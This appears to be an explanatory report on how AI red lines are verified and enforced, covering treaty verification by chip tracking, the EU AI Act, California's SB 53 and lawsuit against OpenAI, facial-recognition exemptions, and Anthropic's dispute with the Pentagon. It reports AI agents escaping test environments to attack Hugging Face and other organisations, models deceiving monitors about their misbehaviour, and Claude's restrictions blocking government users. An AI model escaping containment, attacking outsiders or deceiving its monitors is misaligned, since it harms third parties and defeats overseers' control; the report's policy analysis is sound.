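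The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has the strongest powers but less experience. In its *Call for participants*, the Commission asks experts for help with "embedded evaluations" of the riskiest models, and it has also held a workshop on the qualifications and independence outside evaluators should have. A regulator that lacks its own methods will probably depend on the few organisations that already know how to test these models, and those organisations depend on developers for access.

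### What governments could check about each other

Under an international red line, governments would have to check one another's developers, and some of them might be cheating. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how nuclear inspectors handled a similar problem. A 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told the two apart with a detector that measured neutrons from their warheads, which were different.

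Experts from either side could check that measurement, but no instrument gives a comparable reading of the harm an AI model could do. Interpretability research, which tries to work out what the numbers inside a model mean, has not yet produced evidence that experts would generally accept.

Most proposals for verifying capability limits measure computing power rather than capabilities. Training a leading model takes a huge number of specialised chips, which come from only a few factories. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) assesses the main verification methods, assuming that the party trying to cheat is a well-funded government.

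| What to check | Method | How ready it was in November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Where the chips are | Inspectors count them and install cameras | Could start at once, if countries let inspectors in |
| Where the chips are | Each chip proves its own location | Needs new or modified chips with better protection against tampering |
| Whether anyone is training a large model | Inspectors repeat a sample of the recorded work | Needs a data centre that both sides trust |
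| Whether anyone is training a large model | Inspectors limit the data flowing between groups of chips | Needs minor changes to existing technology |
| Whether anyone is training a large model | A tamper-proof processor watches each chip | One version could be ready for fitting to existing chips in under two years |
| Whether testers have the right model | The test runs in a sealed part of the chip | Basic versions were close, but a government might defeat them |
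| Almost anything | Whistleblowers and interviews | Well established and likely to work |

A chip can prove roughly where it is by replying to a signal from a server at a known location. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives back within 4 milliseconds is at most 600 kilometres away. A cheater could delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but could not make the signal travel faster. The weak point is the secret key the chip uses to sign its reply, because anyone who extracted it could have another machine reply instead.

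Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to find out what they are used for. Suppose a treaty bans training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations, and each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A run of that size would take about 69 million chip-hours. A data centre with 100,000 chips has 876 million chip-hours a year. If inspectors can account for 95% of them, the remaining 44 million are too few for a banned run, but the 88 million left over at 90% would be enough.

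If inspectors could account for 95% of the time at two such data centres, 88 million chip-hours would still be unexplained, and developers are getting better at training one model across several sites. Inspectors would therefore have to add up the unexplained time across a whole country. Small sites matter too, since two centres with 5,000 chips each could together complete the banned run in a year. Partly for this reason, Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret data centres.

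Some researchers consider limits on data flow especially promising. Chips training a model must keep exchanging updates to it, while chips using a model to answer questions only need to send out text. For a model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each, one full exchange of updates is 2 terabytes. If inspectors limited a group of chips to sending 1 megabyte a second, the group could still send a quarter of a million tokens of text every second, but a single exchange of updates would take 23 days. Compression would shorten that time, so the limit would need a wide margin.

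Relying on whistleblowers is the cheapest verification method, and they can reveal things that cameras can't, such as what a training run was for. But a government that wanted to cheat would choose its staff carefully and punish anyone who talked.

Scher and Thiergart say that the vast majority of their verification methods still needed years of research, but they conclude that governments could probably verify many agreements even at short notice, because access to buildings can often make up for missing technology. Verification at short notice therefore depends on the United States and China letting each other's inspectors into the places where they keep their most valuable software.

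Even perfect verification of how much computing power a country had used would not show what its models could do. The same amount of computing power produces more capable models each year as training methods improve. If better methods halved the computing power needed for a given ability each year, then after three years a training run just under the limit could produce a model that would have needed eight times as much computing power at the start.

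Governments could also test each other's models directly. A sealed part of the chip can run only code that both sides have approved, and can confirm that the model being tested is the one in use. That would stop a country from submitting a weaker model for inspection, but it would not make the testers better at finding hidden abilities.

### Proving that a capability is absent

To prove that no model in a country has a dangerous capability, inspectors would have to show four things: that they had found every model, including secret and stolen copies; that each was the genuine version; that their tests would have revealed the capability; and that nobody could easily add it later. If they were 90% sure of each, and the four were independent, they would be only 66% sure of all four.

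Testers can rule out a dangerous ability in a weak model by showing that the model fails at something much easier. For example, a model that can't write a simple working program can't carry out a sophisticated cyberattack. This is harder with the best models of 2026, which can do a skilled programmer's work for a day or more and fail at few easy tasks.

Developers can sometimes use how they trained a model as evidence that it lacks a dangerous capability. In 2025 researchers from AISI and the non-profit EleutherAI trained small models on text from which they had removed material relevant to biological weapons. The models knew little about the subject, and extensive retraining on such material did not fully restore the knowledge. But the models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it, and a much larger model might work some of it out from ordinary biology.

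The burden of proof may matter more than the exact threshold. If a regulator has to prove that a model is dangerous, developers can release every model whose safety is uncertain. Requiring developers to prove safety would keep all of those models unreleased, including many harmless ones. Supporters of capability red lines generally prefer the second rule, but with today's tests it would block many models.

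### The EU's powers over developers

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models and request access to them. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that these powers cover any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it is based, and that the Commission can fine a company for refusing a request for information. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

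The part of the AI Act closest to a capability red line carries less than half the maximum penalty of the bans in Article 5. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million, compared with €1.4 billion for a prohibited use.

The unit that would evaluate the models has 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). METR's investigation of one incident at OpenAI took three people six days. A team of 36 could examine one developer thoroughly but might struggle with several at once.

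The Commission first used its powers in August, when it asked leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). In October it turned to the attack on Hugging Face and to a separate case at Anthropic, whose Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these documents insufficient and sent formal requests. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said the Commission's requests to developers covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

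According to a Commission spokesperson, the inquiries had not gone beyond requests for information by 6 December, and the Commission was assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open that month or in January. Lawyers also disagree about whether the Act covers a developer's internal testing.

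The duty to assess and reduce systemic risk is not a red line. The EU's code of practice comes closer because it commits developers not to proceed if the risk is unacceptable, but each developer decides what is acceptable. If AI agents escaped from a company that had judged the risk of escape to be low, the Commission could argue that the company had assessed the risk badly, but it could not cite a forbidden capability.

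### California's law and its lawsuit

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. All developers covered by the law must report serious safety incidents to the state and may not punish employees who raise concerns about catastrophic danger. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer.

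SB 53 can turn a company's own red line into a legal duty, though the law itself does not prohibit any capability. A developer that promises not to release a certain kind of model can be penalised for releasing one. In February 2026 the watchdog group The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required. OpenAI denied it and said the group had misread the framework. The dispute shows the drawback of letting companies write the rule, since vague promises are harder to break.

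SB 53 defines a serious incident narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts only if someone dies or is injured. A model deceiving its developer to get round controls counts only if it happens outside tests designed to bring out such behaviour and shows that catastrophe has become materially more likely. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, so it is arguable whether OpenAI would have had to report the attack. According to research cited by Schwab and colleagues, the law also has no way to add up related incidents that are each too small to count.

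When California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, it relied on older, more general laws. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI broke the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. It also alleges that OpenAI's conduct is a public nuisance, meaning an interference with rights that a whole community shares.

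California Attorney General Rob Bonta says OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices. According to the complaint, the company acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. Bonta also accuses it of developing models that "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior" (quoted in Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to its published technical reports and the safeguards it has added since the Hugging Face hack.

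The state wants $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If a court counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, the total would be

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

That would be insignificant to OpenAI. If the court instead counted every customer the company had misled, a million customers would bring the total to $5 billion. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations.

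The court orders Bonta is asking for could matter more than the money. A judge who found a public nuisance could order OpenAI to change its practices, for example by forbidding it to test hacking agents on any computer that can reach the internet. Such an order would restrict the company before anyone else is hurt, but it would bind only OpenAI and would probably still let it build the agents. The suit itself punishes deception and carelessness after the fact, so it does not enforce a red line.

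California Attorney General Bonta's office announced its investigation in September and served a subpoena at the end of that month, which is fairly quick for such cases. His office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) adds that the state is monitoring whether the rest of the AI industry obeys its laws.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

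The fastest intervention was the US order of June 2026 that led Anthropic to switch off its two most capable models for every customer. The Commerce Department based the order on export controls, which normally stop companies from sending sensitive goods and technology abroad. These controls can also cover giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States, so Anthropic could not comply just by blocking users in other countries.

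In practice this came closer to a capability red line than anything in Europe or California. A government made a developer take specific models off the market, regardless of how customers were using them and without waiting for a court. Unlike a capability red line, though, the legal rule concerned who could have access, so Anthropic could keep the models, continue developing them and, in principle, sell them to Americans. Developers also could not know in advance which abilities would lead to such an order, because no threshold had been published.

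The Commerce Department also houses CAISI, so one department has both the testers and the power to act on their findings. A published threshold could tie the department's decisions to test results, and companies could then challenge a decision by disputing the test. Without a threshold, a developer can't tell how to avoid the next order, and other governments can't tell whether the purpose is safety or commercial advantage. Export controls are also a poor basis for an international red line, because the United States can use them to restrict its own companies' models but not to make a Chinese developer withdraw one.

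## Exemptions for police, national security and research

Governments write most prohibitions on AI, and they often exempt their own armed forces, intelligence agencies and police. This is a serious gap in a ban on facial recognition, because many people who want such a ban worry mainly about how the state will use the technology.

### Military, defence and national security

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems that organisations sell or use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion covers private contractors as well as public bodies. An intelligence agency could scan a crowd with live facial recognition, or infer people's religion from their faces, without breaching Article 5.

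The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion a little. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that a face recognition system sold to both the police and an intelligence agency has to comply with the Act. But recital 24 of the Act lets the agency use a system designed for the police for national security, and that use is exempt from the Act, including the ban.

It is often hard to tell whether a camera is serving national security or public security. The EU's Court of Justice defines national security as protecting the state and society from activities that could seriously destabilise them, such as terrorism. Public security, which the Act does cover, involves the more general and permanent risk of disorder and crime. In *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Verfassungsblog, 2024), the legal scholar Plixavra Vogiatzoglou doubts that anyone can apply this distinction reliably, least of all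 a developer who has to decide before selling a system. Critics fear that governments will stretch "national security" to cover work such as border control.

Vogiatzoglou thinks the exclusion in Article 2(3) may also contradict a 2020 ruling on communications data. The Court held that only purely governmental activity is exempt from EU law on national security grounds, so EU law applies if a government makes private companies help. Article 2(3) doesn't make that distinction. EU data protection law would still apply to an agency's system if, for example, the photographs had originally come from a company.

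### What the police may do

The police have no such general exclusion. Their only exceptions are the three for live facial recognition, which they may use to find victims and missing people, prevent imminent threats, and find suspects in serious crimes. A crime is serious enough if it is on a list of 16, including murder, rape and armed robbery, and carries a maximum sentence of at least four years in the country concerned.

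These exceptions apply only in countries that pass a law adopting them. A country can adopt all three or only the search for missing people. Even with such a law, the police must assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system in an EU database. Each approval from a court or independent authority must limit the place, the time and the people sought. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the police must be looking for a specific person unless there is a terrorist threat. If they start an urgent search and the authority then refuses permission, they must stop at once and delete everything they collected.

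The rules for searching recorded footage are much lighter. Police looking for a known suspect in old recordings need approval, but they can request it up to 48 hours after starting. They need no approval to identify an unknown person filmed committing a crime, even one that is not on the list, such as bicycle theft. These rules, like the Act's other postponed high-risk rules, will not apply until December 2027.

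The table shows how the Act treats the same software in different hands.

| Who uses it | For what | Treatment under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Police, live | Finding a shoplifter | Banned |
| Police, live | Finding a kidnapped child | Allowed with a national law and approval |
| Police, on recorded footage | Identifying a shoplifter | High-risk, with no approval needed |
| Shop, live, for itself | Spotting known shoplifters | High-risk, though data protection law may forbid it |
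| Intelligence agency, live | Following a suspected spy | Outside the Act |

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a search counts as live unless the delay is so long that the person has probably left, so the police cannot avoid the ban by waiting ten seconds. But they can wait until a demonstration is over and then search the footage for a suspect under the lighter rules. The ban therefore protects people from being stopped on the spot, but it does little to reassure those who stay at home for fear of being identified, because the police can still learn their names later.

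### How governments got these terms

The police exceptions were in the Commission's first proposal, in April 2021. A presentation that year from the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate, listed three other prohibitions as "absolute" and put live facial recognition in a separate category. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for a full ban on live use. It dropped that demand in December, after three days of talks with governments, as Biometric Update's *EU's provisional AI Act deal limits remote biometrics use after marathon negotiation* reports.

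The Parliament did win narrower exceptions. The Commission had proposed a list of 32 kinds of crime with a maximum sentence of at least three years. The final list is half as long and covers more serious crimes.

The security exclusion, by contrast, widened during negotiations. The Commission had proposed excluding only military AI. Governments added defence and national security to their version in 2022, and the Parliament accepted this in the final talks. Governments had tried almost the same wording in 2021, in a proposed law on the privacy of electronic communications.

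### Hungary's law against Pride marches

Hungary's parliament challenged the ban on live facial recognition less than two months after it took effect. On 18 March 2025, under Prime Minister Viktor Orbán, it passed three amendments that effectively banned Pride marches, made attending one an infraction (a petty offence) and let the police use facial recognition for every infraction, including jaywalking. Previously, the police could use it only for infractions that carried a jail sentence, according to Civic Space Watch's *Law bans Pride and expands facial recognition surveillance*.

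*New biometric surveillance laws in Hungary violate the Charter of Fundamental Rights* (Simon, Iwańska and colleagues, 2025), by campaigners at four rights groups, argues against the law. The police send a still image to a system at the national forensic institute, which compares it with photographs from identity cards, passports and driving licences. The system returns the five closest matches, and the police decide which might be the suspect. At most one of the five can be right, so searching for 1,000 marchers would produce 5,000 matches, at least 4,000 of them wrong.

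The campaigners argued that these searches are live because the amended law connects the police directly to the system, so they could identify a marcher within moments. They based this on their reading of the law and had asked the police to confirm how the system worked in practice. The European Commission took no position, and a spokesperson said that legality depended on whether the police used live or retrospective software, according to Biometric Update's *Hungary called out for plan to use facial recognition for LGBTQ surveillance*. Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the AI Act in the European Parliament, thought the Hungarian law appeared to allow live use at Pride and so clearly fell under the ban.

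Simon and colleagues also argue that the ban covers the policing of infractions, though Hungary could have replied that it covers only the policing of crimes and that an infraction is not a crime. They point out that Hungarian law handles infractions under the same data protection rules as crimes, and they cite a ruling in which the Court of Justice looked at the nature of an offence and its penalty as well as its official label. Their reading is more sensible, because otherwise the police could scan a crowd for jaywalkers but not for burglars. If they are right on both points, no exception could have covered the law, since attending a march is not on the list of 16 crimes.

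None of this stopped the Hungarian government. No regulator could yet enforce Article 5 when the marchers gathered in Budapest in June 2025, and enforcement would have fallen to an authority chosen by Orbán's government. The digital-rights network EDRi wanted the Commission to intervene, and warned in *The Commission must uphold the AI Act and fundamental freedoms in Hungary* that inaction would embolden other countries.

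The march went ahead anyway, and the organisers estimated that more than 350,000 people took part, according to PBS's *Tens of thousands march in the first Budapest Pride*. In October the government threatened to prosecute anyone who took part in a Pride event in the city of Pécs. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee (2025) and other groups complained in a submission to a UN expert that the state could collect the fines as if they were taxes, leaving people no effective way to challenge them.

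Orbán's election defeat in April 2026 helped the marchers more than the AI Act did. Days later, the Court of Justice struck down the 2021 law against LGBT "propaganda" on which the bans relied, according to the Los Angeles Blade. The police allowed that June's march, although rules that could be used against the marchers remained in force. *Hungary cuts anti-LGBT legislation* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) reports that parliament voted by 139 to 51 on 13 October to remove the anti-LGBT provisions from the 2021 law. A separate law allows the use of facial recognition for any infraction, and if parliament leaves that power in place, a later government could use it against another march.

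Human rights law gives protesters some protection where the AI Act does not. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights ruled for a man whom Moscow police had identified with facial recognition after his peaceful solo protest on the metro. The ruling does not depend on whether police run the facial recognition search live, but a protester may wait years for a similar judgment.

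### City bans and federal agents

American city bans have a similar gap, but it comes from the US constitution rather than from negotiation. A city cannot regulate the federal government, so San Francisco's ban binds the city's police but not the FBI or immigration agents working there. In January 2026 The New York Times reported that immigration agents in Minneapolis, which has a similar ban, were using facial recognition, including to identify protesters. Congress could restrict these agents' use of it, and the federal moratorium bill would cover them.

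### Are the exemptions justified?

Governments have a good legal argument for leaving national security out of the AI Act. The EU has only the powers its members have given it, and its founding treaty makes national security "the sole responsibility of each Member State". Recital 24 of the Act adds that international law is better suited to regulating military AI. Requiring an agency to list its systems in a public database would also help the people it was watching.

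The case for the police exceptions is that some searches are urgent. If someone abducts a child near a railway station, police using live cameras might find the child within the hour, while searching recordings the next day could be too late. Face searches can also find people who have evaded the police for decades. In 2023 a journalist used a public face search engine to find photographs of Daniela Klette, a suspected member of the German militant group Red Army Faction who had been in hiding for about 30 years. Police arrested her in Berlin a few months later. That search used pictures from the internet, so it supports the case for face searches in general but not for live cameras. Governments can also point out that a judge may refuse any request that goes too far.

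Critics reply that the treaty does not require an exclusion as wide as Article 2(3), given the Court's 2020 ruling. They also think a judge's approval offers less protection than supporters believe, because the judge hears from the police but not from the thousands of people the cameras will scan. Once the cameras are in place, the law limiting their use can change quickly, as Hungary's did in a day.

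The exemption for missing-child searches is fairly easy to defend, since the searches are short and someone outside the police has to approve them. The national security exclusion is much harder to defend, because the Act replaces the ban with nothing. EU lawmakers could have left supervision to each country but made the exclusion depend on independent approval under national law. That would have respected the treaty's division of powers better than regulating the agencies directly, though some governments would surely have objected too.

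### Military models

Limits on dangerous capabilities also often fail to cover armed forces. Most existing rules apply to companies that offer models to customers, so they do not cover a defence ministry that trains a model for its own use. Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act also excludes systems that a company builds only for the ministry. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, which binds the countries that ratify it, has an exception for national security too, though governments must still respect their human rights obligations.

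A military AI model is safer than a public one in some respects. Its users have security clearance, so would-be terrorists cannot try to jailbreak it. Armed forces can also argue that they need dangerous models to prepare defences against those built by others. But foreign spies have strong reasons to steal such a model, and AI agents that escaped from a military laboratory would be no easier to stop than those that escaped from a company.

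Even a small military exemption could defeat a limit on training. One exempt military data centre with 100,000 chips, the size in the earlier example, could complete 12 banned runs a year. A company that wanted to build a banned model could also seek a defence contract to build it under the exemption. A treaty could bind states directly, as the Biological Weapons Convention does.

### Research before release

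The AI Act has two exemptions for research. Article 2(6) excludes systems and models that developers build and use solely for scientific research. Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" before a system or model goes on the market or into service. These exemptions do little harm when a ban covers a specific use. If a university tests emotion recognition on volunteers, none of them loses a job because of the result, and the ban applies as soon as an employer starts using the software.

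Dangerous capabilities differ from banned uses because they can cause harm before a product is released. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during testing, and some lawyers argue that Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act exempts such testing. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model supports their argument, since it excludes models used for research or prototyping before release.

One argument against applying the exemption is that it does not cover testing "in real world conditions", and Hugging Face's servers were real. However, the Act defines such tests as ones that developers carry out outside a laboratory or simulation to gather data, whereas OpenAI had meant to keep its agents in a sealed environment. A better argument is that Article 55 requires developers of the riskiest models to assess dangers that stem from a model's "development" as well as its sale and use, which would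 make little sense if everything before release were exempt. The exemption also does not cover tests of a model that is already on the market.

Another dispute is whether the Act covers models that a company uses itself but does not sell. The Commission's guidelines count "in-house development or deployment" as putting a system into service, which would bring it under the Act. The Future of Privacy Forum thinks this is hard to reconcile with Article 2(8) and needs clarifying. On one plausible reading, the Act starts to apply when a company's staff begin using a model for ordinary work, but not while researchers are still testing it. California's SB 53 is clearer because it requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models.

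Researchers need some exemption because nobody can find out whether a model has a dangerous ability without testing it, and a small university team could not afford to meet product-launch requirements for every experiment. But neither reason requires exempting a company that is training one of the world's most capable models.

The research exemption would weaken a capability red line more than the security exclusion weakens the ban on live facial recognition. Even with the exclusion, the ban applies to ordinary police work, and people wrongly targeted by an intelligence agency may have a claim under human rights law. With the research exemption, a red line would take effect only at release, so any developer could build the dangerous model, even though it could be stolen or escape before then. A military exemption would exempt fewer projects, though possibly the most dangerous ones. It would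 also be harder to remove, because rival governments would have to open their laboratories to each other. The EU could end the research exemption for the largest training runs by amending its own law.

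## Voluntary bans and limits set by companies

A company can refuse to sell AI to an army or a police force even where the law exempts them from a ban. Several companies have done so, and others have promised to hold back models that become too dangerous. Announcing a limit is easy, so the tests of such a promise are whether it was specific, whether outsiders could see a breach, what the company gave up to keep it, and whether the company kept it despite competition or government pressure.

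### Facial recognition, emotions and weapons

In June 2020, during protests over the police murder of George Floyd, three large companies limited their facial recognition business within a four-day period. IBM stopped offering "general purpose" facial recognition software. Amazon barred police from using its face-matching product, Rekognition, for a year, though charities could still use it to look for trafficking victims and missing children. Microsoft said it would not sell facial recognition to US police departments until Congress passed a law grounded in human rights.

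Amazon made its moratorium indefinite in 2021, and Microsoft's condition remains unmet. None of the three companies appears to have withdrawn its promise by 2026, but IBM and Amazon have interpreted theirs narrowly. In 2023 The Verge reported that IBM had won a £54.7 million contract from the British Home Office for a system that would match faces for the police. IBM said this was consistent with its promise because the system could not scan crowds. In 2024 the US Justice Department disclosed that the FBI was starting to use Amazon's Rekognition to find images of items such as weapons. Amazon replied that its moratorium covered only police comparing faces in criminal investigations.

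These promises cost the three companies little, since none of them depended on sales to the police. They also did little to stop the practice, because police could buy from specialists such as Clearview AI. The false matches that led to the arrests of Robert Dillon and Angela Lipps came years after the moratoria began.

In June 2022 Microsoft withdrew the feature of its face software that inferred emotions, partly because scientists do not agree on what an emotion is. Existing customers had a year to stop using the feature, and they could see when it was gone. Microsoft kept the ability for an app that describes the world to blind people.

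In 2018, after employees protested against its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing drone footage, Google published a list of AI applications it would not pursue. The list included weapons, and surveillance that violated international norms. Google deleted it in February 2025. Two senior executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, pointed to global competition over AI and argued that democracies should lead in AI. In its new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for international law but does not name any forbidden use. The change was easy to see because the list was public, but a breach in a secret military contract would have been much harder to spot.

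### How a usage policy works

Most AI companies set their limits in a usage policy, which customers accept by contract. Suppose a policy forbids inferring employees' emotions, and an employer asks the model to rate staff by how angry they sound. If the model runs on the supplier's servers, software can flag the request, someone can review it, and the supplier can close the account. But the supplier sees only what passes through its model, so it would miss an employer who asked for plain transcripts and rated the anger by other means. The employees usually can't enforce the policy because they are not parties to the contract.

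A supplier sees even less of how a government uses its model on secure systems. The best account is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from Anthropic's dispute with the US Defense Department (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War). Anthropic's ordinary commercial models have safeguards that can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov, its version for national security agencies, only records a risk score for each prompt. Anthropic cannot see the scores or the prompts, and it cannot alter the model or shut it down once the Department has it. The court therefore described the usage policy for military work as "a purely contractual limit". If the Department had broken the policy, Anthropic would probably have found out only from a leak or a contractor.

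### The two limits on Claude

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. Anthropic's policy for this work was already looser than its commercial one. It allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

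In autumn 2025 the Department asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that lawmakers had written surveillance law before AI changed what surveillance could do. Limiting surveillance to lawful uses therefore did not satisfy Anthropic. For example, an American agency can often buy people's location records from data brokers, and AI could assemble them into profiles of millions of people without anyone breaking a law.

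Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, made the government's argument that operational control belongs to the president and the Department, "not a tech company", as Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, makes a similar case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* and stresses the uncertainty that arises when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Department, said Anthropic had suggested that officials could call it in real time to request an exception. No commander under attack would want to depend on that call, but Anthropic had no technical means of blocking a use it had not approved, so the commander could have gone ahead and dealt with any contract dispute afterwards.

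Michael also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. Press reports in the court record identify the operation as the raid of 3 January 2026 that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Before the Department took any action against the company, Amodei had told it that Anthropic did not object to that use.

### From a contract dispute to a blacklist

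On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would label the company a "supply chain risk", a designation meant for suppliers who might sabotage or subvert military systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since together they imply that Claude is both a danger to national security and essential to it.

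Anthropic refused on 26 February, after repeatedly offering to help the Department move to another supplier. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology and gave the Department six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence. The formal designation followed on 3 March. The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" on the draft contract.

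The contract was worth at most $100 million a year, but Anthropic estimated in court that the government's measures, if all of them stood, could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least 20 times as much. Amodei said publicly that the designation would not affect the "vast majority" of customers, according to an April court order quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a law blog. He told employees that the public saw the company as heroes and that its app had risen to second place in the app store, so refusing also brought Anthropic some new customers.

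### Why two courts disagreed

The Department had used two different laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. Neither case was about whether the Department had to buy Claude, since everyone agreed that it could choose another supplier, as the judge noted in March in the *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*. The fullest account of the second ruling is Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

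| | District court, California | Appeals court, Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Law | Military procurement law passed in 2010 | Supply chain security law passed in 2018 |
| Risk covered | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function |
| Why the government acted | Mainly to punish public criticism | Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
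| Result | Designation set aside | Exclusion upheld, 2–1 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated Anthropic's free speech and due process rights, and that Hegseth had no authority to order contractors to boycott the company. The evidence of retaliation was strong. In his memorandum justifying the designation, Michael complained about Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and the government had by then conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands.

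The judges in Washington applied a broader law. The majority accepted that Anthropic had noble intentions but ruled that they did not matter. Anthropic may be unable to change a model it has already delivered, but it trains each new version, and the Department will eventually need one. The judges also noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The California court had examined one such case, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. It found that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

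Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the 2018 law covers deliberate subversion, not a supplier that openly enforces its own terms. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. Her reading of the law seems better, because a supplier that announces its restrictions before signing a contract gives the buyer a chance to go elsewhere.

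The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Anthropic argues in its petition that the majority gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). Morse thinks the full court will probably agree, since it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

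### What other suppliers did

Hegseth had told Anthropic that the Department had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. Hours after the Department cut ties with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Department. OpenAI's published contract terms allow use for all lawful purposes. They bar the model from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Department policy requires human control, so the Department could loosen that limit by changing its policy. After criticism, OpenAI added a clause against deliberate domestic surveillance of Americans.

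OpenAI argued that its protections were better than a usage policy because its models would run in the cloud with its own safety software and security-cleared OpenAI employees would be involved. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater". A supplier that runs the model can notice breaches that Anthropic could not, but this visibility is of limited use if the contract permits what the supplier sees.

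Employees of Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting the company, and four technology trade associations also filed one, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The trade associations also had a commercial reason to support Anthropic, because their members could face the same treatment.

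### Promises to stop building

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 AI companies made commitments alongside those of governments. They promised to publish thresholds at which a model's risk would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risk below those thresholds. Each company chose its own thresholds and could revise them. Some missed the February 2025 deadline for publishing a framework.

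Anthropic made a stricter promise in 2023, to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. It dropped that unilateral commitment in February 2026, the same month it defied the Pentagon. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said it made little sense for the company to bind itself alone while competitors raced ahead. The new policy relies more on published risk reports and on recommendations for the whole industry.

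Anthropic's two decisions are less inconsistent than they look, because keeping each promise had different consequences. Keeping the limits on military use lost Anthropic a customer, but it could go on building better models. If it had paused alone, it could have lost its place among the leading developers, and rivals would have built the dangerous models anyway. The argument about rivals also applies to limits on use, though, since the Pentagon could get much of what it wanted from OpenAI.

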